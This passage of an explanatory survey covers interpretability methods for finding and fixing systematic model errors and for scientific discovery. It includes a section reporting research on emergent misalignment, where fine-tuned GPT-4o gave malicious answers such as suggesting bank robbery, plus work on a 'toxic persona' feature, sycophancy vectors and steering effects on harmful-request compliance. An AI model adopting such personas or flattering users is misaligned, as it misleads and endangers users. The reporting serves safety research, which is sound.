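A developer can also search for systematic errors by collecting the model's mistakes and looking for what they have in common. Domino, which Sabri Eyuboglu and colleagues introduced in 2022, automates this. It uses a separate network, trained to match images with captions, to turn each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images have similar lists. Domino then looks for clusters of similar images on which the model makes the same kind of mistake, and finds the phrase that best fits each cluster, such as "a car in the snow".

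Eyuboglu and colleagues' method for finding groups of images on which a model does poorly needs only the images, their correct labels and the model's outputs. It can also find weaknesses unrelated to shortcuts, such as poor performance on a rare kind of patient with too few training examples. They tested it on many models whose weak groups they already knew, and it did better than earlier methods of this kind but still missed many of the groups. It can only find clusters that the separate network used to represent the images can tell apart, and a network trained on everyday photos and captions may not distinguish two kinds of chest X-ray.

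Someone still has to work out what a cluster means. In 2023, Nari Johnson and colleagues showed people clusters from two such methods and asked them where an object detector did badly. People did somewhat better with the clusters than with a simple baseline, but they still had trouble forming correct ideas about where the detector failed. An automatic caption may help, but it can mislead if it describes something the images share by chance.

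A more basic limitation is that these methods need mistakes to group. They would work well on the mark model, because its errors include 50 healthy patients whose images all carry the mark. The COVID-19 networks made hardly any mistakes on images from their own dataset, so the methods would have had almost nothing to group until DeGrave and colleagues obtained images from elsewhere. The horse classifier got most of the tagged photos right. Its failures would have been horses without a tag, and people seldom notice when a group of photos all lack the same thing. SpRAy could find the tag because it also groups the maps of correct answers.

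Lapuschkin and colleagues compared SpRAy with an analysis that used only the models' scores. The score-based analysis singled out birds, dogs and sheep, on which the two classifiers performed very differently, but gave no reason to examine horses, boats or aeroplanes. The researchers also grouped the horse photos by whether they contained a hurdle, and both classifiers did better on those that did. The Fisher vector classifier used the hurdle itself as a cue, whereas the deep network's maps highlighted the horse in mid-jump and the rider's knees, but not the hurdle. A developer who concluded from the scores that the deep network did better because of the hurdle would therefore probably have been wrong.

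## Once the cause of a systematic error is known, can it be removed?

Suppose the developer of the mark model discovers that it relies on the scanner mark. Training another model on the same 1,000 images won't help, because the mark still predicts the labels just as well. Mucsányi and colleagues note that inputs and labels alone may not be enough to learn which cue a model should use. To fix the model, the developer therefore needs information from elsewhere, such as a radiologist's judgement that the corner of an X-ray doesn't matter. The developer can use that information to change the data, the training objective or the trained model.

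### Changing the data

The simplest repair is to crop the corner off every image. This fails if the same scanner also makes its images slightly darker, because the model can then use darkness to identify them just as well as it used the mark. The COVID-19 networks may have had this problem. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped the letters on one X-ray, the network still rated it as almost certain to show the disease.

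Balancing the data deals with both cues at once. Originally, the mark matches the diagnosis on 900 images and not on the other 100. If the developer counts each of these 100 exceptions nine times, the mark and the darkness each match the diagnosis on only half of the weighted images. But the 100 exceptions now make up half of the training weight, and the model may memorise them. Balancing is also impossible when there are no exceptions, as in the COVID-19 datasets whose positive and negative images came from separate sources.

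Sometimes the fault lies in particular training examples, such as wrongly labelled ones. In 2017, Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang used influence functions, an older idea from statistics, to trace a model's errors back to such examples. The method estimates how the loss L, a measure of error, would change on a test case t if the developer removed a training example z:

change in L(t) ≈ (1/n) ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

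Here n is the number of training examples. Each ∇L gives how the loss on one example responds to small changes in the model's parameters, and H describes how the average training loss curves around the trained model's parameters. A negative result means the model would probably do better on t if it were trained without z.

The factor (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z) estimates how the parameters would change if example z were removed. Suppose a model just outputs the average of 100 numbers, which is 4, and one of those numbers is 104 because of a typo. With squared error as the loss, the formula predicts that removing this number would lower the average by 1.00, and the actual drop is 1.01. With the formula, the developer of a large network doesn't have to retrain it once for every example, but the estimate is rougher because H is too large to calculate exactly.

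Orgad and colleagues report that Koh and Liang used influence functions to detect mislabelled examples and improved accuracy. Orgad and colleagues also cite a 2025 robot-learning project that used influence functions to find harmful demonstrations and achieved state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original training data.

Shortcuts are harder to remove by deleting examples. The mark model learned its rule partly from 450 marked images of diseased patients, all correctly labelled. Deleting these images would leave only 50 images of the disease.

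### Penalising the wrong reasons

A developer can also leave the data alone and change what training rewards. Andrew Ross, Michael Hughes and Finale Doshi-Velez proposed in 2017 that an expert should mark the parts of each input that ought not to matter. Training then minimises

−Σₙₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙⱼ (Aₙⱼ · ∂(Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)/∂xₙⱼ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ².

The first term is the usual loss, which is small when the model gives a high probability ŷ to the correct class k of each image n. In the second term, Aₙⱼ is 1 if the expert has ruled out pixel j of image n and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much a slight change in that pixel would change the model's output, so the term penalizes sensitivity to any pixel the expert has ruled out. The third term keeps the parameters θ small, and the two λs set the strength of the penalties.

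For the scanner mark, the expert would set A to 1 in the corner of every image. A model that ignored the corner would incur no penalty there, so training would favour models that relied on the lungs, even though the mark still predicted the label.

This repair works only when the cue has a location that someone can draw a box around, which rules out a blur or a darker exposure that covers the whole image. The penalty also measures only the network's response to slight changes, so the network might still react when the mark disappears completely. Even if the penalty works, the model may learn another shortcut that nobody has ruled out.

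Ross and colleagues also described a method that doesn't need an expert's markings. The developer trains a series of models, penalising each for relying on the inputs that earlier ones used, and an expert then chooses the model with the most sensible explanation. This can produce models that don't rely on a shortcut, but the expert still has to recognise which one is right.

### Retraining only the last layer

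The other repairs start from a trained model. In an additive model, the developer can redraw a curve, as the pneumonia researchers did with asthma. A deep network has no such curves, but its last layer is usually similar to an additive model, multiplying each feature from the earlier layers by a weight and adding up the results.

Polina Kirichenko, Pavel Izmailov and Andrew Gordon Wilson argued in 2023 that retraining the last layer can be enough. They found that networks relying on a shortcut had often learned the proper features too, but gave them too little weight. The developer therefore freezes the earlier layers and fits new weights for the last layer on a small dataset in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. If the mark model's last layer computed 4 × mark + 1 × lungs, retraining might change this to 0 × mark + 3 × lungs.

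Retraining only the last layer takes little compute, and the developer doesn't have to identify any internal feature. But it requires balanced data, and somebody has to know the shortcut to balance them. It also fails if the earlier layers never learned to detect disease in the lungs, because the last layer then has no better feature to use.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) presents a way to remove a systematic error when no balanced data exist. Marks, Rager and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using short biographies. In the training set, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

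The classifier consisted of a small language model called Pythia-70M, which the team left unchanged, and a linear classifier that they trained on the activity of its second-to-last layer. They had also trained sparse autoencoders to split the language model's activity into features. Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Estimate how much switching off each feature would change the classifier's loss, and keep the features with large effects.
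2. Have a person read text on which each of these features is active and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Switch off the irrelevant features.
4. If necessary, retrain the linear classifier on the same biased data.

In the first step, switching off a feature of strength f changes the loss by about −f × s, where s is the average slope of the loss as its strength goes from f to zero. If f is 2 and s is −0.3, switching the feature off raises the loss by about 0.6, so the classifier was relying on it. The team estimated s from ten points between f and zero.

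Marks and colleagues inspected the remaining 67 features and judged 55 irrelevant, including some that promoted female-associated words in biographies of women. The table gives results on the balanced test set. "Matches gender" is how often the output agrees with the person's gender, so a classifier that ignored gender would score 50%.

| Classifier | Correct profession | Matches gender | Worst-served group, correct profession |
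|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on biased data | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, linear classifier retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The first row implies that the original classifier was right about 99% of the time on male professors and female nurses, but only about a quarter of the time on female professors and male nurses. After the full repair, those figures were about 95% and 91%. Retraining on biased data didn't bring the error back, presumably because the language model's gender features stayed off, so the linear classifier had little gender information to use.

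The autoencoders were important to this result. When Marks and colleagues looked at individual neurons instead, they could interpret almost none of them. Even when they used the balanced data to choose 55 neurons to remove, accuracy reached only 75.5% overall and 41.5% for the worst-served group. But the autoencoders missed 1% to 15% of the variation in the model's activity, and nobody can inspect a cue in the missing part.

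The classifier in the last row was trained on balanced data. Since the language model stayed frozen throughout, this is an example of training only the last layer. The classifier did about three points better than SHIFT for the worst-served group, and it needed no autoencoders and no one to read features. However, SHIFT can work even when the training data contain no male nurses or female professors.

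The team also tried Gemma-2-2B, a larger model, and removed 43 of the 46 features they inspected. This left the classifier getting only 76.0% of professions right. Retraining the linear part on the biased data raised accuracy to 95.0% overall and 92.9% for the group with the lowest accuracy. Training on balanced data gave 95.0% overall and 93.1% for the lowest group.

A simpler repair worked about as well as SHIFT with retraining. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biased biographies and training a linear classifier on an early layer of Pythia-70M. The classifier reached 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% for the group with the lowest accuracy. On the later layer that Marks and colleagues had used, overall accuracy was 86.5%.

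The post also reports a test of which of the 55 features mattered. Removing only the ten closest to the input, which respond to individual words, gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% for the worst-served group. Removing only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%. Much of the repair therefore came from ignoring certain words, which can be found with a simple text search. The post concludes that the biographies are too easy a test, but says SHIFT might still be useful for concepts that no list of words captures.

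Removing features can also take away information that the model needs. A language model that associates nurses with women should lose the stereotype but still recognise that "Maria" is usually a woman's name. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) tested whether this is possible in Gemma-2-9B. Removing the features that contributed most to the model's outputs reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions without making it worse at recognising names. For bias about education, removing features chosen by correlation worked better. A method of choosing features that works for one bias may therefore not work for another.

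### Personas behind broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. In one sense, the insecure code was the known cause, but that didn't explain why the effect was so broad.

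In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the explanation inside the model. They reproduced the effect by fine-tuning on bad advice in fields such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on incorrect car advice made suggestions such as robbing a bank.

The team used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare the model's activity before and after fine-tuning. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most on a set of test questions. Then they steered the model with each feature by adding a multiple of its direction to one layer's activity while the model generated text. Ten features stood out because adding them made the original model misbehave and subtracting them made the fine-tuned models behave better.

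The strongest feature was active on text by morally questionable characters, and the team named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others were active on sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o had learned to imitate such characters during its original training on human text. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthened those features because they made the advice more likely, and this also brought out the characters' other behaviour.

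Subtracting the feature suppressed the misbehaviour, but when the researchers chose how strongly to steer, they allowed up to 10% of answers to become incoherent, which would hardly be acceptable in a commercial assistant. Strengthening the toxic persona increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, whereas strengthening a sarcasm feature could cause factual errors. Suppressing one persona may therefore leave other kinds of misbehaviour in place.

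Ordinary training repaired the model more easily, and it did not require knowing about personas. Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, the misalignment score had fallen to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, lowered it to 0.5% in the same number of steps. On a wider range of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour remained above their original levels after 180 steps.

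The feature was more useful as a warning. When only 5% of the fine-tuning data were bad, the toxic persona feature was already clearly more active, but the misalignment score was still zero. The score rose when more of the data were bad. A developer monitoring the feature could have checked the data before the behavioural test showed anything wrong.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) supports the main finding. It repeated the comparison on four open-weight models. Steering with single features produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time in normal models and brought the rate in misaligned models back to nearly normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Data repair could start with these stories, but removing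 them could also remove much of what a model learns about fiction and crime.

In such comparisons, a feature found only after a model has gone wrong might be a by-product of the change. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) therefore extracts the persona directions before any harmful fine-tuning. It also compares their effects with those of matched random directions, because any large disturbance might interrupt the misbehaviour.

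### Persona vectors and their side effects

Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025 in work connected with Anthropic, provide a way to find such directions without an autoencoder. The developer first has to name the trait, such as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them regardless of the facts. Then the developer prompts the model to answer the same questions with and without the trait. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, give the formula as

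v = (average of h over answers with the trait) − (average of h over answers without it),

where h is the model's activity at one layer, averaged over the words of an answer. If the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1) in a layer with just two numbers, the vector would be (2, 0), so the trait would correspond to a rise in the first number.

The most direct way to use v is to subtract a multiple of it whenever the model generates text. Another method, preventative steering, adds v during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. While v supplies the trait, the model's weights don't have to change as much to produce it, so less of the trait should remain once v is gone.

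Chen and Andy Arditi compared the two methods in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*. They took Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, and taught it 1,000 facts from after its training data ended. Learning these facts also made the model more likely to hallucinate, or make things up. The researchers then made each kind of steering just strong enough to bring hallucination back to its original level.

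| Model | Accuracy on the new facts |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | about 6% |
| Fine-tuned, no steering | 93% |
| Fine-tuned, vector subtracted while answering | 37% |
| Fine-tuned with preventative steering | 79% |

Subtracting the vector while the model answered also substantially lowered its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, whereas preventative steering left that score intact. The post calls the loss of new facts under preventative steering minor, but a drop from 93% to 79% is considerable if the fine-tuning was meant to teach those facts.

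MMLU can miss other side effects. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that encouraged hallucination or sycophancy, with different amounts of preventative steering. They measured both MMLU scores and whether the models complied with harmful requests. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 percentage points within any series of tests.

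Steering Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct against hallucination changed its refusals far more than its hallucination. The success rate of harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark fell from 72.3% to 4.4%, while the hallucination score was still 77.3% at the strongest setting. This side effect made the model safer, though Tang and colleagues think the steering may mostly have offset damage that the hallucination data had done to the model's refusals.

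The effects of steering against sycophancy were smaller and less consistent. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the HarmBench success rate rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while compliance with unsafe requests on another test, XSTest, fell slightly. In a larger Qwen model, the HarmBench rate was unchanged, but compliance on XSTest rose from 42% to 59%, which a developer who checked only MMLU and HarmBench would have missed.

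Each of these results comes from a single run, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Tang and colleagues also steered only one layer, whereas Chen and Arditi steered all of them, which may help explain why the traits were harder to suppress.

The usual way of extracting the vector doesn't work in some models. Zeng and colleagues tested 53 traits in two models, and one of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, refused to produce examples of "evil" answers, so there was nothing to average. They got a usable vector from a fine-tuned variant and transferred it to the original model. They also steered the other model, Qwen3-8B, with two vectors at once and found that some pairs weakened both traits. Those experiments were meant to strengthen traits, not suppress them, but they give a developer reason to test repairs together even when each has worked alone.

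## How do researchers use trained models to discover structure in data?

The asthma rule that made the pneumonia models dangerous also suggested that hospitals were giving people with asthma faster or more intensive care, which a health researcher might have wanted to study. A developer looks for such a pattern in order to remove it, while a scientist wants to keep the pattern and can discard the model after understanding it.

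Most discoveries of this kind follow the same four steps:

1. Train a model to predict one quantity from others, and check on held-back data that it does better than chance.
2. Find out what its predictions depend on.
3. State that dependence as a hypothesis about the world, in the terms of the field.
4. Test the hypothesis without relying on the model, for example with a proof, an experiment or data from elsewhere.

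Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, illustrate the procedure with convex polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces and no dents. Suppose a researcher trains a network to predict the number of faces from the number of vertices (corners), the number of edges, the volume and the surface area. An attribution method would show that the prediction rises with each extra edge, falls with each extra vertex and ignores the other two inputs. The researcher might then guess Euler's formula,

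faces = edges − vertices + 2.

A cube has 12 edges and 8 vertices, so it has 12 − 8 + 2 = 6 faces. Davies and colleagues point out that simpler methods would also find this formula, and that neural networks become useful when the relationship is more complicated or the objects are harder to describe.

The first step shows only that a relationship exists. If a network predicted every number of faces correctly, the researcher would know that the four inputs contain the answer, but wouldn't know the formula. A poor score is even less informative, because the relationship may be too complicated for that network to learn.

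A hypothesis with a good score may also fail on kinds of examples the researcher didn't collect. For example, a square picture frame has 16 vertices, 32 edges and 16 faces, but Euler's formula predicts 18 faces. Tests on convex solids would not have revealed this, because no convex solid has a hole. The fourth step therefore often includes a search for counterexamples.

### What turns a pattern into a discovery

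The third step requires more than reading the model correctly. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) separates understanding how a model works from connecting it to what scientists already know, and argues that a discovery needs both. A physicist who learns that a network multiplies its third input by its seventh has understood part of the network. If those inputs are mass and acceleration, the physicist can also recognise their product as force. *Explainable Machine Learning for Scientific Insights and Discoveries* (Roscher, Bohn and colleagues, 2019) likewise considers knowledge of the field a prerequisite for any scientific result, and says that an algorithm usually can't supply the explanation alone.

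Researchers disagree about how much understanding is necessary. Some programs search for short equations that fit the data, and their developers often call these equations interpretable because they are short. In *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*, Rowan and Doostan (2025) object that an equation can be short without anyone knowing why it holds. They want interpretation to reveal a mechanism, but concede that this makes it doubtful whether a discovery can be both interpretable and truly new. If understanding a finding means connecting it to known mechanisms, a finding with no such connections can't be interpretable.

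The method of interpretation also has to suit the purpose. In *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025) distinguish checking whether a model has learned a concept researchers already have in mind from discovering a new one. A probe can do only the first, because the researcher has to choose which concept to train it to detect. Allen and colleagues point out that a post hoc explanation can produce a false finding if either the model misrepresents the data or the explanation misrepresents the model.

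### Do better predictions come with clearer topics?

Scientists often want to know what is in their data without having a particular quantity to predict. Allen and colleagues count the results of such exploration among the major discoveries of machine learning. In 2000, for example, researchers grouped breast cancers by gene activity and found subtypes that led to new ways of diagnosing and treating the disease.

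A topic model does something similar for text. It represents each topic as a list of probabilities for words, and each document as a mixture of topics. The probability of a word in a document is

p(word) = Σ (share of topic in document) × (probability of word in topic).

If an article is 70% about film and 30% about business, and the word "star" has a probability of 0.02 in the film topic and 0.001 in the business topic, its probability in the article is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.001 = 0.0143. Researchers don't specify the topics in advance. Training finds topics, and each document's shares of them, that make the words in the documents probable. People then read the most probable words of each topic to see what it is about.

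Researchers used to compare topic models by their likelihood, meaning how probable they made the words of held-back documents. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, tested whether the winners also had topics that made sense to people. They devised a test called word intrusion, which works as follows:

1. Take the five most probable words of a topic.
2. Add an intruder, a word that is improbable in this topic but probable in another.
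3. Shuffle the six words and ask people which one doesn't belong.

Most people easily see that "apple" is the intruder in "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow". If a topic's words have no common theme, people have to guess and are right about one time in six. The score for a topic is the share of people who find the intruder. One topic from newspaper articles contained "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight people who saw it picked "taxis" as the intruder, although the model had put that word in the topic.

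Chang and colleagues trained three kinds of model on 8,447 articles from the *New York Times* and 10,000 from Wikipedia. Probabilistic latent semantic indexing (pLSI) fits a separate mixture of topics to each document without assuming anything about which mixtures are likely. Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) assumes that the topics in a document are nearly independent. The correlated topic model (CTM) allows topics to be correlated, as politics and law might be. The table gives each model's average log likelihood per word on the fifth of the documents held back from training, where numbers closer to zero are better.

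| Texts | Topics | LDA | CTM | pLSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 50 | −7.3214 | −7.3335 | −7.3384 |
| *New York Times* | 100 | −7.2761 | −7.2647 | −7.2834 |
| *New York Times* | 150 | −7.2477 | −7.2467 | −7.2382 |
| Wikipedia | 50 | −7.5257 | −7.5332 | −7.5378 |
| Wikipedia | 100 | −7.4629 | −7.4385 | −7.4748 |
| Wikipedia | 150 | −7.4266 | −7.3872 | −7.4355 |

CTM had the best likelihood in three of the six comparisons. Its largest lead over LDA was with 150 topics on Wikipedia, where it gave the average word a probability about 4% higher. CTM also scored best in five of the six comparisons on a related measure, how high the model ranked the words that actually appeared.

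When people did the word intrusion test, LDA scored best in most cases and CTM scored worst. Across all the models, a higher likelihood went with a lower intrusion score. Adding topics usually improved the likelihood, but Chang and colleagues suggest that the finer topics were less useful to people.

A second test measured whether the model had assigned sensible topics to documents. People saw the title and first few sentences of an article, along with four topics. The model had given three of these a large share of the article, and people had to pick out the fourth, the intruder. A correct answer scored zero, while picking a topic with a 20% share when the intruder had 1% scored ln(0.01/0.20), or about −3. LDA and pLSI generally beat CTM again. Articles on one clear subject, such as the Lindy Hop dance, scored well, while the article "Book", which covers history, science and commerce, scored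 badly. On this test, though, the scores of LDA and pLSI hardly changed with the number of topics, so the conflict between likelihood and human judgement came mainly from CTM.

Chang and colleagues mention that the word-intrusion test may have underrated CTM. That model finds topics that tend to occur together, so the intruder sometimes came from a closely related topic, and people could miss it even when the original topic was clear. The study still showed that researchers can't use likelihood to determine which model has the most readable topics.

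Researchers still use the word intrusion test, which *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021) describes as a way to measure coherence through behaviour. The alternative is to ask people to rate each topic directly, usually on a three-point scale. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026) names the cost of paying people as one of the main obstacles to human evaluation, but it still ran word intrusion on specialised texts to compare human judgements with automated scores. It also added a test of whether people can tell two topics apart. Without this second test, a model could do well by producing 50 clear but nearly identical topics.

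### How three measurements led to a theorem about knots

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in space, like a tangled string with its ends joined. Mathematicians tell knots apart with invariants, quantities that stay the same however the loop bends or stretches. Some invariants are algebraic, such as the signature, which is always an even whole number. Others are geometric and come from the space around the knot. For most knots, this space has a natural hyperbolic (negatively curved) shape with a definite volume.

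Davies and colleagues suspected an undiscovered link between the two kinds. They generated data on millions of knots and trained a network with three layers of 300 units to predict the signature from geometric measurements. It was right for 78% of held-back knots, against a baseline of 25%. Its errors were never larger than 2, the gap between neighbouring values, since signatures are even.

The researchers then calculated how sensitive the network's error was to each measurement:

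rᵢ = average over all knots of |∂L/∂xᵢ|,

where L is the error and xᵢ is the measurement. Three measurements stood out, and did so again when they retrained the network ten times. A new network that received only these three predicted the signature as well as the original.

All three measurements describe a tube around the knot. The tube's surface has two natural directions, the meridian around the tube and the longitude along the knot. Cutting the surface open and laying it flat gives a parallelogram. One side is given by a positive number λ, the longitudinal translation, and the other by a complex number μ, the meridional translation, whose real and imaginary parts are the other two measurements.

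The network's work ended there. The mathematicians plotted the three measurements against the signature and came up with a new quantity that combined them, which they named the natural slope:

slope = Re(λ/μ) = λ · Re(μ) / |μ|².

The slope measures how far the parallelogram is from being right-angled. Suppose someone sets off from a meridian at a right angle and walks along the tube until they meet the meridian again. Their path amounts to one trip along the knot minus some number of turns around the tube, and that number is the slope.

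The slope was roughly twice the signature. A linear model that used only the slope was also right 78% of the time, so the slope captured everything the network had learned about the signature. For example, one knot with 12 crossings has λ = 27.7228 and μ = −1.2838 + 0.5145i, which gives a slope of −18.6. Half of that is −9.3, and the signature is −8.

### The conjecture that failed

The mathematicians first conjectured that the difference between twice the signature σ and the slope could never exceed a fixed multiple of the volume plus a constant:

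|2σ − slope| < c₁ · volume + c₂.

Several large datasets supported this conjecture. The team then tried to disprove it by building about 36,000 knots from closed braids with many repeated twists, and found counterexamples.

In *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021) show that no bound depending on volume alone can limit the difference between a knot's slope and twice its signature. They take three strands of a knot that run in the same direction and twist them together q times. For large q, the slope is about −9q and twice the signature is about −8q, so the difference grows by about 1 with every twist, while the volume stays below a fixed limit. Heavily twisted knots are rare in a random sample, which is why this failure had not shown up in the datasets.

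The theorem that replaced the conjecture adds another geometric measurement, the injectivity radius:

|2σ − slope| ≤ c · volume / (injectivity radius)³.

This radius is small when the space around the knot contains a very short loop. Heavy twisting creates such a loop, so the bound rises with the difference. In most knots the radius isn't especially small, and the data suggest c could be as low as 0.3. The mathematicians proved the theorem without using the network, by constructing surfaces bounded by the knot. They also proved a version that replaces the radius with corrections for short loops that link the knot an odd number of times.

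### Did they need a neural network?

Davis (2021), in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, thinks that ordinary statistics would probably have been enough. The network had only about a dozen inputs. Three of them mattered, and their relationship to the signature was simple. Deep learning does best with problems such as recognising images, which have thousands of inputs and no small group that determines the answer. Davis, a computer scientist who says he knows little knot theory, adds that people chose the invariants, invented the slope, searched for counterexamples and found the proof.

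Later work supports him on the size of the network. *KAN* (2024) introduces Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, which learn a curve for each connection instead of a single weight. One with about 200 parameters predicted the signature with 81.6% accuracy, compared with 78% for the original network, which had roughly 300,000. The paper also mentions an unpublished result from a Georgia Tech laboratory, in which an ordinary network with 60 parameters reached 80%. Both smaller models were neural networks built after Davies and colleagues had shown that there was a link to find, so they don't show that a statistician would have found it in 2021.

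A basic linear regression on the three measurements could easily have missed the relationship, because calculating the slope involves dividing by |μ|². A statistician would have needed a more flexible method or a good plot. Mathematicians had studied both kinds of invariant for decades without noticing it, perhaps only because nobody had looked at them together in a large dataset.

It is also unclear how many more such links exist. *Illuminating new and known relations between knot invariants* (2022) reports a systematic search for invariants that could be predicted from polynomials or from up to three other invariants. The most interesting results were relations between single invariants. Links that require several invariants at once, like the one between the signature and the slope, seem to be uncommon or hard to detect.

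Davis accepts that a second result in the same *Nature* paper owed more to deep learning. It concerns pairs of permutations, which are ways of reordering a list. Each pair has a short formula called a Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial and a diagram of points and arrows called a Bruhat interval. Mathematicians had conjectured for 40 years that the diagram alone determines the polynomial. The diagrams can have more than 360,000 points, too many for anyone to spot a pattern by eye.

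Davies and colleagues trained a network on these diagrams and measured which points its predictions depended on most. Each arrow in a diagram stands for a swap of two items, although the network didn't receive these labels. Swaps involving the first or last item appeared among the important parts more often than expected. This led the mathematicians to a way of dividing every diagram into two pieces, and they proved that one such division always yields the polynomial. They also conjectured that any division of this kind yields it, which would settle the 40-year-old question if true. The conjecture held in a computer check of more than three million diagrams, but the paper doesn't prove it.

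The knot network narrowed a dozen candidates to three, while the second network highlighted a feature the mathematicians had not expected to matter. Davis still objects to describing either as "guiding human intuition". In his view, the mathematicians learned from the networks which ideas were worth pursuing and then had to work out why.

### Substructures that predict an antibiotic

In chemistry, researchers finish by testing what they learned from a model in an experiment. *The Millennia-Long Development of Drugs Associated with the 80-Year-Old Artificial Intelligence Story* notes that only a few antibiotics from new classes have appeared in the past 40 years, which is a problem because bacteria become resistant to the old ones. Felix Wong and colleagues (2024) used a model to look for a new class of antibiotics.

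According to *Advances in deep learning for antimicrobial research*, researchers measured how well 39,312 compounds worked as antibiotics and how toxic they were to human cells. They used the results to train groups of graph neural networks, which treat a molecule as a set of atoms joined by bonds. The networks then predicted both properties for 12,076,365 other compounds.

To find out what the high-scoring compounds had in common, the team searched each promising one for a substructure, a connected piece of the molecule, that was enough to produce the high score. Trying every possible piece would take too long, so they used Monte Carlo tree search. This method removes atoms and bonds a few at a time, runs the model on what is left and mostly explores the removals that keep the score high.

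Suppose a model gives a molecule a score of 0.80. Removing one side chain lowers the score to 0.78, and removing a second lowers it to 0.75, but removing a particular ring lowers it to 0.10. The search would keep the ring and discard the side chains. If 30 other promising molecules contain the same ring, the chemist has a hypothesis about a whole class, and can test it by making or buying a few members of the class and some similar molecules without the ring.

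Wong and colleagues bought and tested a small fraction of the compounds they had screened. Among these, compounds that worked against *Staphylococcus aureus* were more common in the classes that the substructures had suggested. *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance* reports that one new class was active against two dangerous resistant bacteria, methicillin-resistant *S. aureus* (MRSA) and vancomycin-resistant enterococci, and also worked in infected mice.

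Those experiments confirm that the class has antibiotic activity, but they don't show that interpretation was necessary to find it. In 2020, Jonathan Stokes and colleagues discovered halicin, an antibiotic unlike most known ones, with a model that gave no such explanation. The substructures made the later search easier to direct, because a chemist who knows which part of a molecule matters can vary the rest. A substructure explains only the model's prediction, so researchers still need further laboratory work to learn how a compound kills bacteria.

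### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, so it might use ideas that people never had. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) looked for such ideas in its network's activity, then tested whether strong players could learn them.

They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activity. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations of the game. In a given position, the researchers compared the continuation it preferred with a worse one that it had rejected, and searched for a vector v that solved

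minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + …, subject to v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at each step,

where z⁺ is the network's activity along the preferred continuation and z⁻ its activity along the rejected one. In practice, the condition also has to rule out a vector of zeros, for example by requiring a small gap. If the activities were (2, 5) and (2, 1), a vector of the form (0, 1) would separate them, and the first number would play no part. The sum keeps v simple by pushing most of its entries to zero.

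Many directions that pass this test will be useless or familiar, so the team filtered them twice. They first trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept, and kept the concept only if the weaker version then played better in new positions of the same kind. Next, they kept a concept only if the network's activity on AlphaZero's games reconstructed the concept's vector better than its activity on human games did, a sign that the concept was rare in human play.

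The researchers turned the remaining concepts, which had no names, into puzzles rather than trying to put them into words. Four world-class grandmasters first solved a set of puzzles on their own. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to puzzles on the same concepts, and finally solved new ones. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often in the last round than in the first.

Orgad and colleagues cite this as an example of interpretability research that proposes a specific use and tests it. But the study had only four players, and they all followed the same course. They may have improved partly because they got used to the puzzles or to AlphaZero's general style. A comparison group that studied strong moves unrelated to the concepts would help show how much of the improvement came from learning the concepts.

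The experiment also raises doubt about whether a discovery must be expressed in a field's own terms. The grandmasters seem to have learned something from examples alone, much as players learn from a coach's games. Gambhir and colleagues would probably want a description of the concept before calling it a scientific discovery, but a chess player may only need to find the better move.

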